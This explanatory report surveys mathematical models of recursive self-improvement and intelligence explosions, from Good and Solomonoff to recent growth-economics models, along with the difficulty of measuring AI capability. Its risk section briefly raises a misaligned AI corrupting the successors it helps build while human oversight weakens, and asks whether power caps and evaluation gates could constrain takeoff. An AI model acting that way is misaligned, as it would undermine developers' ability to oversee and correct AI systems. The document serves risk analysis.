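# Quantitative models of recursive self-improvement in AI

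## What a model of self-improving AI has to answer

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. A quantitative model of RSI is a set of equations that turns assumptions about this loop, such as how much of the work AI does and how hard the next improvement is to find, into a path for AI progress over time. Better systems should speed up the next round of research, but in most fields the next discovery is harder to make than the last. Because these effects oppose each other, the outcome depends on their relative sizes, which verbal argument alone does little to settle.

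The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better ones, and there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

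Good attached no rate, cost of improvement or stopping point to this. About the later machines he asked only, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" An earlier version, Good (1962), was slightly more quantitative. In it Good predicted "giant strides every month" on problems such as medicine. He also guessed that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard to one with that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, but that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. A model needs more detail than that. For example, the first machine might design a successor 10 points better on some scale, that successor might design one 5 points better, and each later gain might be half the one before. Every machine would then design a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain would never reach 20 points.

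In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identified a quantity that a model of self-improving AI needs. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets by using its latest improvement to produce the next. He introduced the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, though he offered it as a simple starting example and not as an argument by analogy. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below 1, a reaction dies away. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been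 enough to reach the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from it.

Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios for AI: a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion". In the fizzle, w units of work produce only log(w) units of improvement. Using base-2 logarithms, 1,024 units of work produce 10 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 10 raises the improvement to only 10.014, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the combustion, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In the explosion, a single system reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

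### What the terms mean

Writers define "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses it for any degree of automation, from humans doing almost all of the work to humans doing none, and includes loops whose gains soon peter out. This report uses Ord's definition because it suits modelling better: a model that starts at full automation cannot describe the years leading up to it. By this definition, RSI is already common, since AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,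 2026). The open question is how much RSI changes the pace of AI progress.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which would exclude even capabilities that double every week. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a definition based on exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention. A self-sustaining doubling every ten years would meet that definition. Below, "intelligence explosion" is used in Chan and colleagues' sense, because someone could check it against a calendar.

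A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Software here includes data, algorithms, code and research processes. Chan and colleagues single it out because a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it requires factories and construction.

AI progress can speed up simply because companies hire more people and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for a *self-sustaining* acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in labour, chips or other outside inputs. They distinguish this from full automation, because a company could hand all of its AI research to machines and still see progress slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. They therefore disagree with Good's claim that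 machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Speed, effort and difficulty

Most models of RSI are differential equations. A differential equation is a rule that gives how fast something is changing, based on its current state. For example, a bank balance might grow at a yearly rate of 5% of whatever is in the account. Solving the equation means finding the path the balance takes over time if it follows this rule at every moment. In models of RSI, the changing quantity is the AI level, A, a single number for how good AI is. Choosing what this number should measure is hard. Its speed of change is written dA/dt, the change in A per unit of time t.

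The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a very general rule of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the symbols used here, the relation that the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* takes from the book is

dA/dt = E / R

E is effort, the quality-adjusted work that goes into improving AI, which Bostrom calls optimization power. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise A by one point. If a field puts in 600 researcher-years of work each year and each point of A takes 60, A rises by 10 points a year. If AI assistants double the effective effort to 1,200, A rises by 20 points a year. But if the easy ideas have meanwhile run out, so that each point takes 120, A again rises by only 10 points a year.

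The relation is true by definition, as the reading guide notes, so any observed speed of progress fits some pair of values for E and R. A modeller can predict nothing from it without specifying how E and R each change as A rises, and that choice determines whether progress stays slow or runs away. In these terms, Good argued in 1965 that smarter machines raise E by supplying more and better effort. His argument includes no claim about R.

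The existence of a feedback loop also doesn't show that E will grow by much. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a search company that makes its own search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom calls the point where a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work "crossover", and this company is far from it. AI might reach crossover abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, the chips of one leading developer could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

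### The shapes that growth can take

Many modellers narrow Bostrom's relation to one convenient family of rules, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to A to the power p:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the current level of AI feeds back into the speed of improvement, and the shape of the path depends on p.

When p is 0, there is no feedback and A grows linearly, for example 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in successive years. The yearly gain is constant, so percentage growth falls from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues label every path slower than exponential "fizzling out", which can mislead because A may keep rising forever on such a path even as its percentage growth fades.

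With p at 1, growth is exponential, and the percentage stays constant. Doubling every year gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that the path eventually overtakes every exponential. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Starting from 100, it reaches 110, then 132, then about 172, and after a fourth month at 40%, about 240. A is finite on every date, however long this pattern continues.

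A finite-time singularity is a more extreme case, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity on a particular date. In the family above, this happens for every p greater than 1. Ord retells a toy version from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. Each time they double the speed, they think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Computing speed is then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 after 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and infinitely many doublings occur before the end of year four. These points lie on the curve A = 4/(4 − t), which the equation gives for p = 2 and k = ¼.

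This path looks unremarkable for most of its length. At the end of year three it has reached 4, while plain yearly doubling has reached 8. It overtakes the doubling only at about year 3.7, less than four months before the singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will actually become infinite. Modellers take the singular date as the latest point by which the equation must have stopped describing the world, much as physicists treat singularities in their own theories. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, had already loosely defined a singularity as "a point where our models break". A model that eventually breaks can still be useful before then. If Solomonoff's curve held until A reached 100 and then failed, it would have correctly described a hundredfold improvement, up to about two weeks before the singular date.

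A model needs a separate assumption about where the real process levels off, which may be below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The process could also stall earlier because of a flaw in the system that began it.

### Why the shape matters for catastrophic risk

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample probably leans towards people interested in the subject, since 182 researchers received invitations and part of the recruiting targeted people who had written about it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. They disagree partly about the shape of the curve, and the series above show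 why that shape matters so much.

Warning time depends on how AI capability grows. If AI first does visible harm at level 8 and could cause a catastrophe at level 16, linear growth leaves eight years between the two, yearly doubling leaves one year, and Solomonoff's path leaves three months. Bostrom classified takeoffs from human-level AI to superintelligence as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days) because society's options for responding differ in each case. Fast growth also makes each newly released system a bigger jump from the one before. Ord points out that this removes the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

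One developer's lead over another also depends on the shape of the growth path. If two companies follow the same path six months apart, the leader's system is always 1.41 times as good as the follower's under yearly doubling, while under linear growth the ratio falls towards 1. On Solomonoff's path the ratio is 1.25 after two years, 2 after three and a half, and 3 after three and three quarters, although the follower is never more than six months behind. Chan and colleagues worry about this because the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A rival who expects the gap to widen may also be tempted to act before it does.

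A model also has to answer whether safety work can keep up. If a safety study needs six months of calendar time and begins when A is 8, it ends with A at 8.5 under linear growth and at 11.3 under yearly doubling. On Solomonoff's path, it ends on the day of the singularity. Some protective work does need calendar time. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time. Human oversight of the research may also weaken just when a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could corrupt the successors it helps to build.

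Fast progress is not necessarily dangerous. AI may also accelerate safety research, and in largely digital fields such as computer security, defence might keep pace with attack. Yudkowsky, who took very fast takeoffs seriously, thought the outcome of one would depend on the AI's goals.

Any of these paths could also be blocked by friction in the loop. Chan and colleagues name four frictions, and omitting one from a model is equivalent to setting it to zero. Because of diminishing returns, each further improvement requires more research, and extra researchers working at the same time may duplicate one another's efforts. Experiments need compute (processing power) and training needs data, and these may not grow as fast as the supply of AI researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Some processes also take a long time regardless of effort, most importantly the training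 runs for leading models, which can last three months or more.

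## Which models already exist, and what they leave out

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) surveyed more than a dozen growth models with some bearing on self-improving AI, but reported a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He sorted the models by nine meanings of "technological singularity" and put none under the meaning he took from Good, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still. The models described cheaper computers, larger economies or growing stocks of knowledge. He thought a model of intelligence itself would need some way to bound the capacities and growth rates of superhuman minds.

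Equations for these scenarios have existed since at least 1985, so the complaint that people argue about the scenarios without formal analysis is false if it means that no equations exist. The complaint is harder to dismiss if it means that the equations describe something other than intelligence.

### The computer scientists' equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a community of computer scientists that buys itself artificial colleagues. Let c be the size of the community, humans and AI together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. In slightly altered symbols, his two equations are

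dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here s is spending, scaled so that s = 1 would buy a second community of the original size in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that the original community doubles x every four years. A community twice as large does it in two. Together the equations give

dc/dt = s + (a/2) × (c² − 1)

Because of the squared term, growth eventually follows the p = 2 path, and c reaches infinity on a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for s = 1, 11.11 years for s = 0.1 and 21.51 years for s = 0.01. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years because computing keeps getting cheaper.

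Solomonoff also estimated that hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every four years, they would cost about $100 million after 40 years. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to s = 0.1, and the model reaches infinity 11 years later. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

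He acknowledged that the weak point is the assumption that computing costs keep falling exponentially. In his equations, every doubling takes the same effort as the one before. He went further in an afterthought, suggesting that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science because its parts could share all their information. Most current modellers assume the opposite, that parallel research effort overlaps.

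A simpler model now attributed to Solomonoff does not appear in his paper. In this model, machine speed first doubles after two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the singularity arrives after four years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the argument but takes the numbers from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain, so at the tenth doubling the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start and the singularity is less than a day and a half away. The model omits the budget, prices and human researchers, all of which affect the date in Solomonoff's own equations.

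The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how much feedback a singularity needs. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that each new unit of world knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If people and computers both add to it, then

dW/dt = 1 + V

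and V becomes infinite on a finite date. The solution can be put in years. Suppose that human work alone would double computer speed every two years. Then computers do less than 1% of the research 14 years before the singularity, 37% of it just under three years before, and 90% of it three and a half months before. For most of its length the path is almost indistinguishable from ordinary Moore's law.

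Moravec thought his link between knowledge (W) and speed (V) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links. The model still produced a singularity when V rose only with the square of W, but not when V was proportional to W.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then looked at the border, p = 1. He started x at 1 and let it grow at the rate x^p. One unit of time is how long x would take to multiply by about 2.7 if it kept its initial percentage growth rate. The singularity comes after 1 unit if p is 2, after 10 if p is 1.1, and after 100 if p is 1.01. Every p above 1 produces a singularity, but if p is barely above 1, the singularity can be so far off that the equation will have stopped applying long before then.

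He also found a case that falls between the two kinds of growth:

dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x)

After one, two and three units of time, x is about 5.6, then 595, then 194 million, while an exponential with the same start reaches 2.7, 7.4 and 20. But x remains finite at every finite time. Squaring the bracket restores the singularity, which then occurs after one unit of time. Ord calls this intermediate class of growth important but neglected, and he bases part of his 2026 paper on a nearly identical equation. He also describes the computer scientists' work as little known, and notes that they considered more varied equations than the recent literature does.

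The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the intermediate kind. In his 2001 model, as Sandberg sets it out, knowledge grows faster the more of it there is, and the computing resources applied to it grow exponentially. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, if knowledge doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, it ends up 32,768 times as large, compared with 16 times if it doubled once every decade. Sandberg objected that Kurzweil had computing resources grow independently of knowledge. If knowledge also increased those resources, the same equations would produce a finite-time singularity.

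Kurzweil defended his choice in an exchange with Moravec and Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity". He saw no theoretical ground for a p above 1. He found a logarithmic factor easier to defend, because the value of a network to each user grows roughly with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows roughly as its size times that logarithm. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because he found infinite information implausible. Neither argument is strong. A network's value to its users does not measure the pace of research, and an equation that predicts infinite information must fail eventually but could still be right about the next ten years.

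The economist Robin Hanson's 1998 model of growth with machine intelligence is often listed with models of RSI, but it has no self-improvement loop, because faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress in the model. Computers get cheaper at a rate the model takes as given. They complement human workers at first, then replace them once they are cheap enough. Sandberg reports that the economy then doubles in months instead of years. This is partly because the model assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because factories can make new machine workers on demand, while humans have to grow up. Wages fall with the price of computers. Hanson's result is therefore evidence that cheap, copyable labour could bring very fast growth even without RSI.

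### What the best-known texts on AI risk did with the mathematics

Chalmers's paper presents a logical argument about self-amplifying capacities. A capacity is self-amplifying if a system with more of it can build successors with proportionately more. If we can build a system 1.1 times as capable as ourselves, and the ratio never falls, 49 generations give at least a hundredfold gain. The formal argument doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so all 49 could take a month or a thousand years. Chalmers adds only informally that AI running on fast hardware would probably improve quickly.

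Chalmers says his argument depends most on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if each generation's gain is only half the one before, as in the earlier series that never reached 20 points. In support, he observes that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But the example doesn't show whether the next invention is as easy to find once the computer exists, which a modeller needs to know.

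Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses more evidence, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Its mathematics consists of illustrative curves that are not fitted to data. As a next step, Yudkowsky asked others to write down each position as a curve of returns on cognitive investment, then state which curves were already inconsistent with history. Someone who expected AI self-improvement to fizzle would have to name a curve that predicts this and is still compatible with how quickly human intelligence evolved.

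Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relates effort to recalcitrance and works out special cases in a short box. The rest of its argument about speed gives verbal reasons why either quantity might rise or fall. The complaint about missing formal analysis is largely fair for these three texts, because they identify the right quantities but don't give them values.

### Two less-cited attempts

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) supplies numerical values for a model in which AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. Humans do the engineering at first, so growth is exponential. Once AI passes the human level, it takes over the engineering, and growth follows dA/dt = kA², where A is AI's intelligence.

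In his worked example, Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and put humans 100 times ahead in 2019. AI then catches up in ten years and reaches infinity 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the human lead moves the date by only five years. Kendiukhov called the example an illustration and its date a likely lower bound. That caution is warranted because a constant k means that equally clever engineers always achieve the same percentage gain, no matter how much their predecessors have already found.

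More unusually, Kendiukhov added random noise. In one set of simulations, the version without noise exploded after 25 periods, while the noisy runs exploded anywhere between 25 and 200 periods or not at all. Strong noise also made the accelerating path look like a plain exponential, which would make the acceleration hard to detect in past data. These results depend on the form of the noise. Kendiukhov made the shocks grow with the square of A, and in exact continuous time even a tiny amount of such noise keeps A from ever reaching infinity, so the explosions in his runs are best read as very large values. His shocks can also push A down, which would mean that developers lost the ability to build what they had already built.

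Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, tried to turn the question into a test that a data centre operator could run. If A improves at a rate of at least a × A^p, with p above 1, a singularity must occur within

A₀^(1 − p) / (a × (p − 1))

where A₀ is the starting level. With A₀ = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, the deadline is four years.

The framework also has conditions that rule out a singularity. Usable electrical power, memory bandwidth and data transfer each limit how fast a facility can process information, and the tightest limit caps the pace of improvement. The framework includes more engineering detail than most, such as backlogs in hardware delivery and operators' ability to cap power, slow down jobs or hold a system back until it passes an evaluation.

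A power cap excludes a singularity only if, with power fixed, A's rate of improvement rises no faster than in proportion to A. If the rate is proportional to A², a singularity still occurs. A user must therefore settle the main disputed point, how strongly A feeds back into its own improvement, before the cap proves anything. Even then, the cap doesn't rule out a system whose capability doubles every week, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

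Measuring p is also harder than Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. They score capability by falling losses on benchmarks, with zero set at a reference date. The measured p depends on how those losses are rescaled, although they state that it does not. Suppose a score rises from 100 to 110 while its yearly gain rises from 10 to 11. Both increase by 10%, so p is 1 and growth is exponential. If we add 100 points to every score, the score rises from 200 to 210 and the yearly gains stay the same. A 5% higher score then goes with a 10% higher gain, so p is about 2, which indicates a coming singularity under their test.

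### Why economists supplied the later models

Economists used to avoid equations like these. Sandberg cites 2007 work by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who considered a model of knowledge growth plausible only if knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. In the A^p family, only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg replied that such an abstract model doesn't need to hold for all time. Kendiukhov says economists also neglected these models because there was little evidence of explosive growth and because models of it had to exclude diminishing returns. He quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2015 still found "remarkably little writing on Singularity in the modern macroeconomic literature".

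Growth theory already contained most of what a model of RSI needs. In 1995, Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort produces new ideas, with terms for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. From 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues applied growth theory to AI, including the automation of research itself. Modellers could then replace the human researchers in the equation with AI systems. Because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, this substitution almost automatically creates a feedback loop. Ord points out that Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same substitution decades earlier. Unlike their models, the economists' version included diminishing returns and used parameters that people had already tried to estimate in other industries.

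Efficiency is also easier to measure than intelligence, because we can count the compute needed for a fixed task, while nobody agrees on a unit of intelligence. But Ord argues that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of AI labour and leaves out the intelligence explosion itself. He regards such models as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. Sandberg made the same complaint 17 years earlier.

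*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several recent models that use Jones's equation with a single measure of research input, including those by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The equation comes from economics, though not all of these modellers are economists. Tadepalli's own model separates the tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

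### What the models contain

The table below covers models that specify a rate of improvement. It omits Hanson's model because AI progress is an input to it. "Delay" means time that more effort cannot shorten, "randomness" means chance in the course of events, and "safety" means any term for keeping AI under control. The entry for the basic efficiency model follows Ord's presentation.

| Model | What A measures | Effort | Recalcitrance | Ceiling | Delay | Randomness | Safety |
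|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Computing power per dollar | Humans plus purchased AI | Same effort for every doubling | None | None | None | None |
| Moravec, 1999 | Computer speed | Humans plus computers | Same knowledge for every doubling | None | None | None | None |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | World knowledge | Knowledge times computing resources | Constant | None | None | None | None |
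| Kendiukhov, 2020 | Processor performance | Intelligence of the engineer, human and then AI | Same effort for every percentage gain | None | None | Shocks to A | None |
| Jafari and colleagues, 2025 | Reduction in benchmark losses | Compute, data, energy and capital | Left for the user to estimate | Caps on pace, not on level | Hardware backlog | Measurement error only | Power caps, throttling, evaluation gates |
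| Basic efficiency model | Output per unit of compute | AI researchers on fixed chips | Rises as ideas run out | None | None | None | None |
| Ord, 2026 | Cognitive capability | Combined with recalcitrance in one general function | Combined with effort | Discussed, not built in | Generation time | None | None |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Technology level behind both capability and efficiency | Humans and AI, divided among tasks | Rises as ideas run out | None | None | Uncertain parameters only | None |

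The safety column has only one entry, the fewest of any, and it is about slowing AI down. None of these models quantifies how trustworthy the systems are or how fast safety research advances. They can estimate how much time a given path leaves for safety work, but not whether that would be enough time to finish it.

Randomness is nearly as rare. Tadepalli draws parameter values at random and runs the model for each draw, which captures uncertainty about the parameters. Once they are set, every path is smooth, so the model can't represent a discovery that happens to arrive two years early or a failed training run. Kendiukhov's shocks are the only attempt in the table to represent luck, and they have the defects described above.

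Most rows have no ceiling on improvement, although Davidson and Houlden do limit how far software can improve. A ceiling is easy to add. For example, multiplying the rate of improvement by (1 − A/K) makes growth stop at level K and removes any singularity. Choosing K is difficult, and a modeller who sets it at ten times today's level will disagree with one who sets it at a million times about almost everything that matters. Researchers have only recently given delay serious attention. Ord finds that a singularity cannot happen unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero.

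Formal models are no longer scarce, and a few existed before most of the famous arguments about AI risk, but they lack variety. Most recent work starts from one equation borrowed from economics and usually omits the parts that bear most directly on risk. In October 2026 Tadepalli still called the work that applies growth theory to AI progress a "still-too-small literature". He also notes that modellers have no agreed measure of the automation of AI research, and that leading developers each report different statistics about it.

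## Choosing what the model measures

A modeller first has to say what A, the AI level, stands for. A ranking of AI systems is not enough for an equation such as dA/dt = k × A^p, because the equation also depends on the differences and ratios between their levels. This is one reason so many modellers measure efficiency, which has an agreed unit, rather than intelligence.

### Efficiency and the number of researchers

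Inference efficiency is how much work of a fixed quality a system does per unit of compute when it runs. Anyone with access to the systems can measure it by fixing a set of tasks and recording the compute each system needs to finish them. If C is the compute a company spends on running AI researchers, Ord writes the size of that workforce, L, as

L = C × A

With C fixed, doubling A doubles the workforce, so the feedback into research is direct. The measure leaves out everything the earlier system could not do with any amount of compute. If a system fixes a bug in a minute of chip time and its predecessor took an hour, the new system is 60 times as efficient at that task, even if neither can design an experiment.

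Training efficiency describes how much compute it takes to build a system of a given ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates it by combining the trend in model capabilities with data on training compute, then separating the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Any flaw in the capability measure also affects the estimate.

Training efficiency also feeds back into research more weakly than capability does. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for training and 40 for running AI researchers. If training efficiency doubles, the company can build the same system with 30 units and run 1.75 times as many researchers. Even if training needed no compute, the workforce would grow to only 2.5 times its original size. To gain more, the company has to use the saved compute to train a more capable system, so the modeller still has to measure capability.

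Chan and colleagues use the concept of an effective research workforce, which grows as AI researchers become more numerous, faster or smarter. They estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge this workforce 100-fold over months or years. The US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much. The effective workforce is close to what a model of research needs, but nobody can count it directly, because counting requires an exchange rate between quality and quantity. A new system counts as ten researchers if it finds in a week what ten copies of the old one find in a week, but there is no exchange rate if it finds something that no number of old copies would ever find.

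Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not enough to establish how much it speeds up AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures cover different periods, and very productive researchers may still have to wait for experiments. Staff may also overrate their productivity. Outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic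 in October 2026* (2026).

### The same progress on different scales

Chess offers an unusually clean measure of ability, and even there the shape of progress depends on the scale. Researchers usually report Elo ratings. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten. Here is a chess program that gains 100 points a year, compared with a fixed opponent who starts level with it (ignoring draws):

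| Year | Elo rating | Playing strength | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 2200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 2300 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 4 | 2400 | 10.0 | 91% |

The progress of chess programs is linear when measured in Elo, exponential in strength, and slowing in games won. In the A^p family, p is 0 if A is Elo and 1 if A is strength. The claim that chess programs improve "only linearly" therefore reflects the Elo scale as much as the programs.

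Whether growth is super-exponential therefore depends on the scale. The earlier series grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40% a month, from 100 to about 240, so its growth is super-exponential on the original scale. The natural logarithm of its size relative to the start is 0.10, 0.28, 0.54 and 0.88 after successive months, and on that scale the monthly percentage gains fall from 191% to 94% to 62%.

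A singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure. On Solomonoff's path, A doubles infinitely often before the end of year four. Each doubling adds the same 0.69 to the natural logarithm of A, so the logarithm also passes every finite value before then. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time.

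Even so, p > 1 isn't a safe test on every scale. Suppose an analyst tracks the logarithm of A along Solomonoff's path and estimates p as the percentage rise in speed that goes with each 1% rise in level. The estimate stays below 1 for the first two and a half years, even though the path leads to a singularity. Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

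### Benchmark indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C here is capability, not compute. The constant a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two and three units above it score 73%, 88% and 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the index is logarithmic, like Elo. When the index rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially.

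An index like this can compare models that never took the same tests, if enough other models link them through shared tests. But the spacing between models depends partly on the assumed curve, and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that separate current models. The zero and the unit are also conventions, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless. On an early version of the scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, according to Epoch AI; on a later one, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154.

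A change in the score's slope would still appear if the scale had a different zero and unit. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also reported that growth in METR's time horizons, described below, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Such a change can have causes other than a feedback loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted that the trend for OpenAI's models accelerated once, in 2024, and the trend for Anthropic's once, in late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but nostalgebraist asked whether it instead came from the delayed arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which had already accelerated OpenAI's trend. If so, it would be a one-off gain and not evidence of a feedback loop.

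### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit, the time human experts take to complete a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a fitted curve relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

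A two-hour task does not necessarily take twice the ability of a one-hour task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Progress from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 was 28 times as fast as from GPT-4 to o1 when measured in minutes gained per month, but only 1.9 times as fast when measured in doublings per month.

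Even the smaller figure is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the speed-up in doublings between 1.3 and 3 times. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show its upper limit. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

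Lee raises another problem, which longer tasks alone would not fix. The test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas much real work depends on other people and has changing goals. A model of RSI that uses time horizons needs to specify how success on the test tasks speeds up research.

### When infinity means 100%

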